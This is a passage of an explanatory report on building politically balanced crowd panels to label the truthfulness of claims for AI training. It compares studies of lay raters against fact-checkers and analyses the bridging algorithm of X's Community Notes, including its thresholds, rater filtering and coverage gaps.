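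A claim's label can depend on whether the panel mirrors the population or gives each party equal weight. Suppose 60% of a country supports party A, 20% supports party B and 20% supports neither. On a seven-point scale, A's supporters rate a claim 6, B's supporters rate it 2 and the others rate it 4. A panel of 30 that mirrors the population gives an average of 4.8, which leans towards true. A panel with 15 supporters of each party gives an average of 4, the midpoint. Allen and colleagues warn that where one faction is much larger, a crowd could certify untruths about minorities. Equal weight avoids this, but here it gives half of the panel to a party with a fifth of the population's support. In a country with many parties, someone also has to decide which of them count as sides.

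Paid raters differ from the public in other ways. In the study by Allen and colleagues, the average rater was 35, two-thirds had a degree and 54% preferred the Democrats. Of the 200 people whom La Barbera and colleagues recruited through Prolific, 47.5% considered themselves Democrats and 22% Republicans. To give the parties equal weight, the organiser would have to count each Republican about 2.2 times as much as each Democrat, so a few unusual Republicans could sway the result. Recruiting more Republicans is better, but it won't make them typical, since those who rate claims online for money may be younger or better educated than most Republican voters.

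Williams, Casas Salleras and colleagues (2025), in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, found that raters' political identity and gender were both associated with significantly different labels, in one task with American images and another with Dutch text. They discuss three remedies: adjusting labels for raters' characteristics, weighting raters to match the target population, and modelling how the groups differ. All three require the developer to record raters' characteristics at the outset and decide which population the panel should represent. That decision is harder for a chatbot with users around the world than for a survey of American voters.

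Pay and quality checks can also introduce political bias. Allen and colleagues paid raters a flat fee, with no bonus for matching the fact-checkers, because a bonus would have exposed the panel to the same charge of liberal bias that fact-checkers face. Many studies exclude raters who get a control question wrong. A control question about a contested claim will remove more people from one side, so organisers should use nonpolitical facts.

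They also need to check that raters are doing the work themselves. Van der Velden and colleagues cite research showing that many crowd workers use tools such as ChatGPT, which tend to repeat the same ideological position. If the raters all relied on one chatbot, even a politically balanced panel could end up providing only that chatbot's ratings.

### Deciding what evidence raters see

In the study by Allen and colleagues, raters saw only the headline and opening sentence, and spent about 36 seconds on each article. Half of them also saw the publisher's web address, which brought their ratings slightly closer to the fact-checkers'. When raters judge the parts of a compound claim, the organiser may prefer to hide who said it. In the experiment by van der Velden and colleagues, hiding the party's name reduced mistakes on vague sentences by about 15 percentage points, though the researchers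 had not planned that analysis in advance. Hiding the name did not reduce the influence of raters' ideology.

Resnick and colleagues tested whether raters do better if they look at evidence first. Liberal and conservative raters judged 374 articles under one of three conditions. Some just read the article. Others also searched for evidence and supplied a link to the best they found. A third group did not search, but looked at links the searchers had supplied. Both kinds of research reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Raters who did their own searches came closest to the verdicts of professional journalists. A panel of 16 or more searchers predicted another journalist's verdict better than a panel of three journalists did.

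This is encouraging, because the same step improved accuracy and narrowed the partisan gap. But some searchers may have just copied a professional fact-check. La Barbera and colleagues mention a study in which crowds performed about as well as experts but often relied on existing professional work. People who distrust PolitiFact would gain little from a panel that copies it. The organiser could record which links raters use and compare the results with and without fact-checkers' pages.

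Searching can also mislead people. *Do Your Own Research*, by Aslett and colleagues, found that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned low-quality sources. The risk is particularly high for new falsehoods, because a search may find mostly pages that repeat them. Resnick and colleagues required a link to the best evidence and pooled many raters, which may have protected their panel.

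The organiser could instead give every rater the same file of evidence. This avoids bad searches but gives whoever compiles the file a lot of influence. One solution is to let raters from each side add sources before anyone votes, an extension of the shared links in the experiment by Resnick and colleagues. Nobody seems to have compared this with a file compiled by staff.

AI can shorten the evidence file that raters use. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 120 statements that PolitiFact had rated on a six-level scale, with at least ten web pages about each. One group of 100 raters could open the full pages, and another 100 could open summaries by Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta. Raters with summaries worked faster, and individual raters in both groups matched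 PolitiFact's exact level 31% of the time, against about 17% for random guessing. The most common of five ratings for each statement matched 42% of the time with full pages and 38% with summaries, a gap that may be due to chance.

The study was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. The groups also differed politically. Democrats and Republicans each made up 40% of the people given full pages, but 45% and 31% of those given summaries. The researchers also told the model to keep its summaries "socially unbiased and positive in nature", which could lead it to soften unwelcome evidence.

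How well a model checks political claims depends heavily on which documents it receives. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested AI models on PolitiFact's archive of more than 24,000 claims. The models were unreliable on their own, even with web search, but did well when the researchers gave them material from a curated database of fact-checks. Newer models may be better at finding evidence, but for a contested claim, relying on a curated database would shift the dispute to who curates it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* shows how easily the choice of sources can lean either way, since its researchers built one chatbot that drew on liberal news outlets and another that drew on conservative ones.

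If a developer used its own model to summarise the evidence, any slant in that model could influence the raters, and their labels could pass it back to the model. It would be safer to use a different model, link directly to the full pages and let raters from both sides report omissions.

### How closely a panel matches fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues formed each panel by drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from the people who had rated an article, then averaged their ratings to get the panel's score. They repeated the draw 1,000 times for each panel size from 2 to 26. The three fact-checkers were experienced freelancers who read the full articles and spent up to 30 minutes researching each one.

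The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same category for 49% of articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and each chose a different one for the remaining 9%. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones. In a trial round, the researchers discussed differences with the fact-checkers and found reasoned disagreement and no sign of careless work.

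Ratings from a panel of eight lay raters who saw the publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. This was statistically indistinguishable from the fact-checkers' correlation with one another, which was 0.62. Raters who did not see the publisher needed a panel of 12 to match the fact-checkers in this way. With 22 raters who saw the publisher, the correlation rose to 0.66, above the fact-checkers' 0.62.

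This comparison is not quite like for like, as Resnick and colleagues point out. The study compared the panel with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other. An average contains less random error, so it is easier to match. If the average correlation between two fact-checkers is $r$ and they are interchangeable, a fourth should correlate with the average of the other three at

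$$\frac{3r}{\sqrt{3+6r}}$$

This gives about 0.72 for all articles, so the panel did somewhat worse than another fact-checker would have. It gives about 0.67 for political articles. The panel did about equally well on political and other news, so on political articles it was roughly as good as another fact-checker.

A developer also needs to know how well the scores separate true articles from the rest. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the panel gives a higher score to a randomly chosen article that the fact-checkers mostly called true than to a randomly chosen one that they did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.86 for 26 raters who saw the publisher and 0.83 for 26 who did not, and larger panels brought little improvement.

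The AUC does not set a cutoff between "true" and "not true", so the researchers chose one using some of the articles and tested it on others. The panel of 26 gave the same verdict as the fact-checkers on 82.6% of articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, and matched their most common verdict on 74.2% of those where they did not. A developer who used these verdicts directly would put many doubtful labels into training, so it makes sense to keep the panel's score and treat articles near the cutoff as uncertain.

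Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a panel of 26 Democrats did not agree with the fact-checkers significantly more than a politically balanced panel of the same size. Choosing raters with more political knowledge did not significantly improve the agreement of a 26-person panel either, though it roughly halved the number of raters needed to agree with the fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

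The ratings were also cheap, at about $0.90 per article for ten people. Using 26 people would cost about $2.30. Having all 26 rate the five factual parts of the tax claim separately would cost nearly $12, and much more if each rater had to search for evidence.

### Using a distrusted judge as the yardstick

All of these results measure how closely a panel agrees with fact-checkers or journalists, whom many Republicans suspect of bias. If fact-checkers are too hard on conservative claims, a panel that agrees with them perfectly makes the same error, and a panel that corrected it would score worse. The results therefore can't show whether the panel is fairer than the fact-checkers, which is the main thing a sceptic would want to know.

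The gap between Democratic and Republican raters could mean that Republicans were less accurate or that the fact-checkers shared the Democrats' outlook. Allen and colleagues found the gap on non-political articles too, which is harder to explain by the fact-checkers' politics, but they cautioned that their sample did not represent either party's supporters nationally. They also repeated the main analysis with four journalists who had covered US politics, whose average scores correlated at 0.81 with those of the three original freelance fact-checkers. This makes it less likely that the result came from an unusual set of fact-checkers, but it doesn't rule out a bias common to the profession.

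Agreement still has some value as evidence, because the correlation would have been lower if fact-checkers had rated one side's articles very differently than a half-Republican panel did. But scoring every article one point too low would not have changed the correlation, which only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together.

A developer could also check the ratings against other standards. Official figures can settle some claims, including the one about the deficit's size. For forecasts, the developer can collect ratings early and compare them with what later happened. It could also hire fact-checkers from both sides and use only the verdicts they agree on. Each of these methods works best on claims that are easier to settle. For disputed readings of evidence, such as whether a tax cut raised wages, there may be no standard that both sides accept, and the developer should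 not assume that raters who are accurate on the easier claims are also accurate on these.

### Why crowds did worse on fresh news

Godel and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. Over 39 days, they sent each of 135 new articles to fact-checkers from major news outlets and to about 90 American adults, and collected a total of 12,883 ratings within 72 hours of publication. They treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. The benchmark was how often one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others, which was 72.8% of the time. A crowd's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' verdict less than 63% of the time, whether the researchers drew its members at random or balanced them by ideology. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%.

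Machine-learning methods that used the crowd's ratings as input reached 68% at best, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the same subset of articles. These methods have to learn from verdicts that someone already treats as correct. If fact-checkers supply those verdicts, a developer who uses such a method brings the fact-checkers' judgement back into the labels.

The choice of articles probably explains part of the difference from Allen and colleagues' study. Godel and colleagues used only sources known for publishing false stories, while the Facebook links in the Allen study included mainstream outlets. In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, Godel and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that ordinary people judge mainstream news much better than news from low-quality sources. Timing is another likely cause, because many of the Facebook articles were months or years old and their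 facts were well established, while fresh stories often had no published fact-check. Godel and colleagues also showed people the full article, while Allen and colleagues showed only the headline and opening sentence.

The two studies also used different benchmarks. Godel and colleagues compared both the crowd and a single fact-checker with a majority verdict, so their crowd did not get the advantage described above. One study sorted articles into false and not false, and the other into true and not true. Because of these differences, the studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

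A developer collecting training labels can usually wait until evidence accumulates, so results on older articles are more relevant. Waiting doesn't help with a chatbot that searches the web and answers questions about this morning's news, because a panel can't supply reliable labels that quickly. For new claims, the developer might do better to train the model to state what is known so far and what is unconfirmed.

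### What an average hides

Averaging the ratings is the safer choice if the developer needs a graded score, but a majority vote may work better if it needs one of a few fixed labels. In Roitero and colleagues' full-page group, the most common rating matched PolitiFact's exact level for 42% of statements and the average for 33%, but the average made fewer large errors.

Averages also rely on the two sides' biases cancelling out. Allen and colleagues expect partisans to distort their ratings about equally in both directions. They cite a study in which it made little difference to tell people that their ratings would affect what social media users saw. But if Democrats rate a claim one point too high and Republicans rate it half a point too low, a balanced panel's average is a quarter of a point too high. Raters who know that their answers will shape a chatbot used by millions may have a stronger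 motive to distort them than participants in a study.

Suppose 13 Democrats rate a claim 7 and 13 Republicans rate it 1. The average is 4, the same as for a claim that all 26 rate 4 because they find the evidence weak. An average alone would give both claims the same label, even though the two sides are certain of opposite answers on the first. The organiser should therefore store each side's ratings separately, which also allows claims to be scored by agreement across parties.

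## Requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree

An organiser who has kept each side's ratings separate can look for claims that both sides accept. This approach, called bridging, ranks items by approval from raters who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. The largest working example is Community Notes on X. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) counted 135 million ratings from 1.15 million people up to March 2025. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can rerun the calculations.

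### From a proposed note to a public one

New contributors begin by rating other people's notes as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They can write their own once they have a score of at least five. The score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can write a short explanation, nearly always with a link to a source. Others can reply with a note arguing that the post needs no correction, but X never shows these replies to the public. Since June 2024, anyone on X with a verified phone number has also been able to request a note.

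X's software scores only notes with at least five ratings, and it counts a contributor's ratings only after they have made ten, according to X's *Contributor scores*. Each note gets one of three statuses: helpful, not helpful or "needs more ratings". After a note qualifies as helpful, X waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings. It waits up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status, according to X's documentation of March 2025. The note then appears under the post for everyone. Contributors can keep rating it, so it may disappear again.

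Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes that reached helpful status in early 2025 did so within about five hours of submission, but only about 12% of notes calling a post misleading reach the public.

X says it displays a note if "enough contributors from different points of view" approve it. The software infers each contributor's viewpoint from their ratings rather than from declared political views.

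### The scoring model

The model dates from the system's pilot, which ran in the United States under the name Birdwatch when X was still Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give this formula for the rating that rater $u$ will probably give note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean $\mu$ reflects how generous ratings are across the system, and $i_u$ is how lenient this rater is. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's bridging score, the part of its approval that the raters' viewpoints and leniency do not explain.

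Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, two raters both have a leniency of 0.05, and a note has a bridging score of 0.1 and a viewpoint factor of −0.3. If the first rater has a viewpoint factor of −1, the product of the rater's and note's factors is +0.3, so the predicted rating is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.95. If the second rater has a viewpoint factor of +1, the product is −0.3 and the predicted rating is 0.35. The bridging score adds 0.1 to both predictions because it doesn't depend on the rater's viewpoint.

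The software learns all these numbers from the ratings alone. It starts with arbitrary values, predicts every rating, and repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the errors. If two raters keep approving notes that others reject, giving the two viewpoint factors with the same sign reduces the errors, so people who vote alike end up with similar viewpoint factors. Which side gets the negative numbers is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every viewpoint factor leaves the products unchanged. Wojcik and colleagues also tried a second viewpoint factor, but it reduced the prediction error only slightly (from 0.076 to 0.073), so they kept one.

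The ratings often fit several sets of numbers equally well. To choose between them, the software adds a penalty for large values and minimises the total:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + \lambda_f (f_n^2 + f_u^2) + \lambda_i (i_n^2 + i_u^2 + \mu^2)$$

In the pilot, $\lambda_i$ was 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ was 0.03, so the penalty on the bridging score was five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoint factors.

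This difference matters most for a note that only one side has rated. For example, nine left-leaning raters, all at −1, might rate a note 0.6 higher than the overall mean and their leniency would predict. The note could appeal to everyone, with a bridging score of 0.6 and a viewpoint factor of zero, or only to the left, with a bridging score of zero and a viewpoint factor of −0.6. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well. Equal penalties would split the extra approval evenly between the two terms. The pilot's penalties assign only one-sixth of it, or 0.1, to the bridging score and the rest to the viewpoint term. A high bridging score therefore requires approval from raters with different viewpoints.

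The protection is weaker when the raters are close to the middle. If the nine raters were at −0.5 instead of −1, the same calculation would put 44% of the extra approval into the bridging score. A note that only one side's moderates approve can therefore score much higher than one that only that side's firm partisans approve.

X displays a note if its bridging score is at least 0.40. The score is added to the overall mean and the raters' leniency, so 0.40 doesn't mean 40% approval. The nine raters at −1 could never get the note displayed on their own, because the extra approval would have to reach 2.4 on a scale that ends at 1. A note with a middling score stays hidden with the status "needs more ratings", even if it already has hundreds of ratings.

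Both the penalties and the threshold are policy choices. Wojcik and colleagues chose heavy penalties because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the five-to-one ratio arbitrary and point out that changing it would alter how many notes appear to have cross-party support.

The current system has the same core but more rules. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the thresholds from X's guide: 0.40 for "helpful", as in the pilot, and −0.05 for "not helpful", compared with −0.08 in the pilot. X also runs the model separately on parts of the data, such as ratings from countries where the programme is well established and ratings of notes on particular topics (X, 2025). The settings may change again. According to public comments to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions,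 in November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate ratings, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

### The same ratings under different rules

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose nine left-leaning and three right-leaning raters judge two notes. All the left raters approve note A, and all the right raters reject it. Six left raters and two right raters approve note B.

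Pooling the ratings puts A ahead, with 9 approvals out of 12 (0.75) against 8 out of 12 (0.67) for B. A leads only because the left has three times as many raters as the right.

The bridging model corrects for this. In a simplified version, left raters have viewpoint $f_u = -1$ and right raters have $f_u = +1$, all raters are equally lenient, and there are no penalties. The model then fits a straight line, approval $= a + b f_u$, where $a$ is the predicted approval of a rater midway between the sides. For note A, the left's approval gives $a - b = 1$ and the right's gives $a + b = 0$, so $a$ is 0.50. For note B, both sides' approval is 0.67, so the line is flat and $a$ is 0.67, which now puts B ahead of A.

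A stricter rule takes the lower of the two sides' approval rates as the score. A gets 0 and B gets 0.67, so B's lead is much larger.

The midpoint rule and the stricter one differ on a further note, C, which all nine left raters and one of the three right raters approve.

| Scoring rule | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings pooled | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Approval at the midpoint | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
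| Lower of the two sides' approval | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

C ties with B on midpoint approval because the left's unanimous support makes up for the right's rejection. C falls far behind under the stricter rule, which uses the lower of the two approval rates. If a developer set the threshold at 0.6, both notes would pass on midpoint approval, but only B would pass under the stricter rule. Any note that passes under the stricter rule also passes on midpoint approval at the same threshold, since the lower of two numbers is never above their average.

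A developer with a balanced panel doesn't need the bridging model to get the midpoint result. With left approval $L$, right approval $R$ and $m$ raters on each side, the ordinary average is

$$\frac{mL + mR}{2m} = \frac{L + R}{2}$$

which is exactly the midpoint value $a$. If nine right raters had judged the notes in the same proportions as the three, A would have 9 approvals out of 18 and B would have 12 out of 18, or 0.50 and 0.67 again. If one side is short of raters, the developer can average each side first and then average the two results.

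This shortcut assumes that both sides are equally far from the middle. If the right-leaning raters were at +0.5, A's approval at the midpoint would be 0.33, and the simple average would overstate it. The model is also useful when nobody has recorded the raters' politics, when some raters are much more lenient than others, or when raters choose which items to rate. All three conditions apply to Community Notes, but a developer can avoid most of them by recruiting a panel and assigning claims to its members.

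The balanced panels in the study by Allen and colleagues, described in the previous section, therefore already used a simple form of bridging. A developer who wants more agreement than averaging requires has to set a minimum level of approval for each side. X uses a similar rule to reject notes, marking a note "not helpful" if each side has at least three raters and an average rating of 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. If two of nine left raters and one of three right raters approve a note, the averages are 0.22 and 0.33, so the note meets this test.

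Requiring a minimum approval from each side makes the result depend heavily on the smaller group. If one of the right-leaning raters who approved note B had rejected it, the note's score under the stricter rule would have dropped from 0.67 to 0.33. Even if 30% of all right-leaning people would approve note A, three of them picked at random would all reject it about a third of the time. With 15 raters on each side, one vote changes its side's approval by only about 0.07.

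The stricter rule is also easier to explain to the public. Anyone can check the claim "Most raters on each side said the evidence supports this" against published votes, but few people could check a bridging score. That may help people see the feedback as legitimate, though the surveys on who should judge did not cover scoring rules.

### What the pilot found

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the model in survey experiments with users who were not in the Birdwatch programme. Each respondent saw a post that a contributor had flagged as potentially misleading. One randomly assigned group saw only the post, another saw it with a note, and both said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the post and note and rated how helpful the note was.

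The December 2021 survey wave had 7,387 respondents and compared notes picked by different scoring rules. One rule was the pilot's original supermajority vote, which selected notes with at least 84% "helpful" ratings. This rule doesn't require the two sides to agree. If 18 left-leaning raters approve a note and 3 right-leaning raters reject it, the note passes with 86%.

People who saw a note chosen by supermajority were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the bridging model, the reduction was 41%. Republicans also rated the bridging model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3 points.

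The real advantage is probably smaller than this. The researchers used the December results to choose between algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. The rules also picked notes on different posts. Before weighting, about 32% of people who saw no note agreed with the claims in posts whose notes the bridging model picked, compared with about 23% for the supermajority rule. The bridging model's notes therefore had more mistaken belief to correct.

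In April 2022, the researchers tested the chosen model on 46 newer notes with 15,935 respondents. Seeing a note reduced agreement with the misleading claim by about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is a better estimate of the notes' effect, though it may be slightly low because some notes had scored just below the display threshold. The April wave did not include supermajority notes, so nobody repeated the comparison on new data.

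Democrats and Republicans differed more in how helpful they found the notes than in how much the notes changed their beliefs. In April, 78% of Democrats found the notes at least somewhat helpful, but only 48% of Republicans did. A note can pass the bridging test among contributors even if most ordinary users who support one party don't find it helpful.

Twitter also ran a randomised test during normal use of the platform between July and September 2022. Users who could see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts with notes than users who could not. The test shows that notes affect behaviour outside a survey, but it does not show whether the notes were correct.

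The survey experiments don't show this either, because the researchers removed notes with factual errors on matters of public importance before respondents saw them. In April they removed three of the 103 notes that had scored 0.3 or more, which were among the top 6% of all notes at the time. They had good ethical reasons to avoid misleading people, but the results therefore describe only notes that had passed both the model and a check by staff.

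### Whether the learned viewpoint is political

The software learns viewpoints from ratings, so the main disagreement it finds may not be political. It could instead be between strict and lenient raters, or between people who want links to official sources and people who don't.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Poland. They ran the core model on all the public ratings to get a viewpoint factor for each note. Because the raters are anonymous, the researchers estimated the political positions of the people whose posts the notes corrected, based on which members of parliament those people followed on X. If the factor is political, notes on left-wing and right-wing users' posts should have factors of opposite sign.

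The sign of a note's factor mostly matched the politics of the post's author. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. For ordinary accounts, the researchers measured how well an account's position on the country's main political divide predicted the sign of the factor for notes on its posts. The AUC averaged about 0.81 across the 13 countries (0.5 is chance), ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.86 in Argentina.

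The main divide differed between countries. In Argentina, an author's attitude to elites and institutions predicted the sign well (0.86), and their left–right position did so only moderately (0.68). In France, left–right position was the better predictor (0.79, compared with 0.59 for attitude to elites and institutions). A developer who balanced a panel in Argentina by left and right could therefore miss the disagreement that matters most there, while a factor learned from ratings would capture it.

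The test shows where notes fall politically, but only indirectly where raters do. It covers only authors who follow at least three members of parliament, and it leaves out deleted posts. The model also pools all countries, and most contributors outside the United States have rated American notes too. About 60% of those who had rated a Japanese note, for example, had also rated an American one. In other countries, the factor may therefore partly reflect people's views on American politics.

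The result also depends on what is being rated. Posts about politics attracted 77% of the ratings in the Community Notes data. If a developer's panel mostly rated claims about medicine and engineering, the main line of disagreement might have little to do with party. In that case, agreement between raters on opposite sides of that line would not show that both parties accept the claim. The safest course is to record each rater's party and check that the factor separates the parties.

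### Deciding whose ratings count

Community Notes also filters the raters. In the pilot, the software calculated provisional statuses for all notes and checked how often each rater's early votes had matched them. It dropped anyone whose match rate was below 66%, along with writers of poorly rated notes, and ran the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. They help against spam and sabotage, but they also create some of the agreement in the final scores by excluding frequent dissenters.

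Since September 2022, contributors have also had a personal reason to rate in line with a note's eventual outcome, because doing so helps them earn the right to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that this incentive changed how people rate. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. Minority raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to notes on controversial topics, a drop of 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

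Strategic voting would produce this pattern, but other things changed at about the same time. Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note and began showing notes to all US users in October 2022. The study had no comparison group that was not subject to the new rule, so it can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effects of the other changes. A developer can avoid creating this incentive by not basing raters' pay or continued membership of the panel on agreement with its verdicts.

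Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, rather than by how often they agree with the outcome. Their method first runs the ordinary model and records the gap between each rater's actual and predicted ratings. It then runs the model again, weighting each rater by $1/\hat{\sigma}_u^2$, where $\hat{\sigma}_u^2$ is the rater's average squared gap. If one rater's average is 0.04 and another's is 0.16, the first counts four times as much. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority loses no influence as long as the disagreement follows a steady pattern.

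On data from July 2023 to June 2024, the new weights reduced the mean error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. This suggests that typical ratings became much easier to predict while the largest errors hardly changed. The researchers also proved that the method gives the most precise estimates of any method of its kind if everyone rates honestly, but they left open whether it would make people rate more honestly.

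Predictable raters are not necessarily accurate, however. Someone who approves every note that favours the left and rejects every note that favours the right would get a high weight, because their ratings are easy to predict once the model has learned their viewpoint. Someone who checks the sources and sometimes sides with the other party would be harder to predict and get a lower weight. The viewpoint term would absorb much of the partisan's influence on the bridging score, but it would not restore the careful rater's weight. Alimohammadi and colleagues tested only how well the method predicts ratings, so before using it for truthfulness labels, a developer should test whether heavily weighted raters do better on claims with known answers.

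### From helpful notes to truthfulness labels

Community Notes raters say whether a note is helpful, which is different from whether it is true. They may reject an accurate note because it is argumentative, badly written or beside the point, or approve a weak one because it fits their beliefs. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes are "not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

A note's status can also change even though the evidence hasn't. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a post on X with an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. A note refuting it gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The poster then asked their more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost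 that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change.

X does make some use of raters' views on accuracy. Raters can give "incorrect" as a reason for their rating. If this reason is unusually common among raters who wouldn't normally choose it for a note like this, the note needs a higher score to earn "helpful" status, and in strong cases X blocks it from that status. This helps keep wrong notes off the site, but it doesn't determine whether the post is true. A note may be hidden because the post is true, because the note was poor or because the two sides disagreed.

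To get a truthfulness label, a developer has to show raters the claim itself and ask how well the evidence supports it. In the April survey, people who had seen a note were less likely than others to agree with the specific claim in a post, but about as likely to call the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a claim is wrong but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. A question about a whole post or article would mix these two judgements.

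The developer should also set the thresholds for "true" and "false" equally far from neutral. Community Notes requires a score of 0.40 to show a note but only −0.05 to reject one, which makes sense when the main danger is showing a bad note. Applied to claims, those thresholds would make the label depend on the wording. If "the tax cut raised wages" scored −0.2, the developer would label it false. The opposite statement, "the tax cut did not raise wages", would score about +0.2 and get no label, although the raters' opinions were the same.

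A middling bridging score, like a middling average, can result from either shared doubt or disagreement between the sides. Giving raters the separate answer "the evidence does not settle this" helps distinguish the two. When most raters on each side choose it, the claim gets the label "undecided". When one side says "supported" and the other says "unsupported", the panel has not agreed on any label.

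The developer has to choose how much approval to require. Twitter chose 0.40 for notes on posts, but there is no reason to expect the same figure to suit claims rated by a recruited panel. The developer could include claims that official records can settle, check how often the panel's labels are right at different levels of approval, and choose a level before looking at the results for contested claims.

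## What requiring agreement costs in accuracy and coverage

A developer that requires more approval from each side before issuing a label will usually issue fewer wrong labels, but also fewer labels overall. Some labels will also come later, because agreement takes time to form. A wrong label trains or tests the model on an error, a missing label leaves the model without direct guidance on the claim, and a late label arrives after people have already asked about the claim.

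Suppose a developer has 1,000 contested claims. If it labels every claim by a majority vote of the panel, and 80% of the labels are correct, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. If it requires both sides to agree, it might label only 12% of the claims, with 95% accuracy. That gives 114 right labels, 6 wrong ones and 880 claims with no label. The accuracy figures are invented, but 12% is about the share of notes that Community Notes displays.

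Requiring agreement prevents 194 errors here and gives up 686 correct labels. If one wrong label does $w$ times as much harm as one right label does good, labelling everything is better when

$$800 - 200w > 114 - 6w$$

which holds if $w$ is below about 3.5.

The value of $w$ depends on the use. It is high for a public correction under a named person's post, because readers see each mistake and the platform can always show nothing. It is also high for a test set, where a wrong reference answer penalises a model for being right. But the 120 claims both sides agree on are probably the easier ones, so a model could do well on them and badly on the rest.

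Labelling everything makes the most sense for training a reward model, since training draws on many labels at once and can tolerate scattered errors as long as they don't mostly favour one side. If 150 of the 200 wrong labels favoured the same party, the model could learn to favour it too.

### Which claims go without a label

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by March 2025, X had displayed 12.0% of notes arguing that a post is misleading and rejected 2.8%. The other 85.2% were still undecided. Notes about elections did worse than average in all four countries they examined.

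| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of the notes about scams, fraud or impersonation. Coverage was lowest for the claims for which a developer most needs a label that both sides accept.

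The percentages alone can't show how many good notes went unseen, because some notes should stay hidden and election notes may be worse on average. Other evidence suggests the loss is large. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite a study in which 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it.

A note can remain undecided because the two sides disagree or because too few people have rated it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows how X's scoring formula produces the second problem. The penalty on large bridging scores works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has $k$ real ratings, and they exceed what the raters' leniency and viewpoints predict by an average of $\bar{r}$, its score is roughly

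$$\bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k+9}$$

To reach the threshold of 0.40, a note with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76, but a note with 50 ratings needs only 0.47. This higher bar for notes with few ratings protects X against flukes and small groups who rate together, but it also holds back many well-supported notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met the core model's other requirements and found that 34% had enough average support and lacked only enough ratings. Many will never get them; among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

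*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, covers September 2025 to March 2026, when both people and AI programs wrote notes. Of the AI-written notes that remained undecided, about 31% had too few ratings, and X's software had blocked the rest because their support was politically one-sided.

A developer can avoid the shortage of ratings by assigning enough people to every claim. In one simulation by Truong and colleagues, 2,000 honest raters each judged all 2,000 notes, and X's algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. When the researchers made the ratings as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it generally left more than 40% unpublished. The two simulations differed in other settings, and the raters in the first were not polarised, so a panel judging contested claims would probably miss more than 1.3%. Still, much of the low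 coverage on X seems to come from relying on volunteers who choose what to rate.

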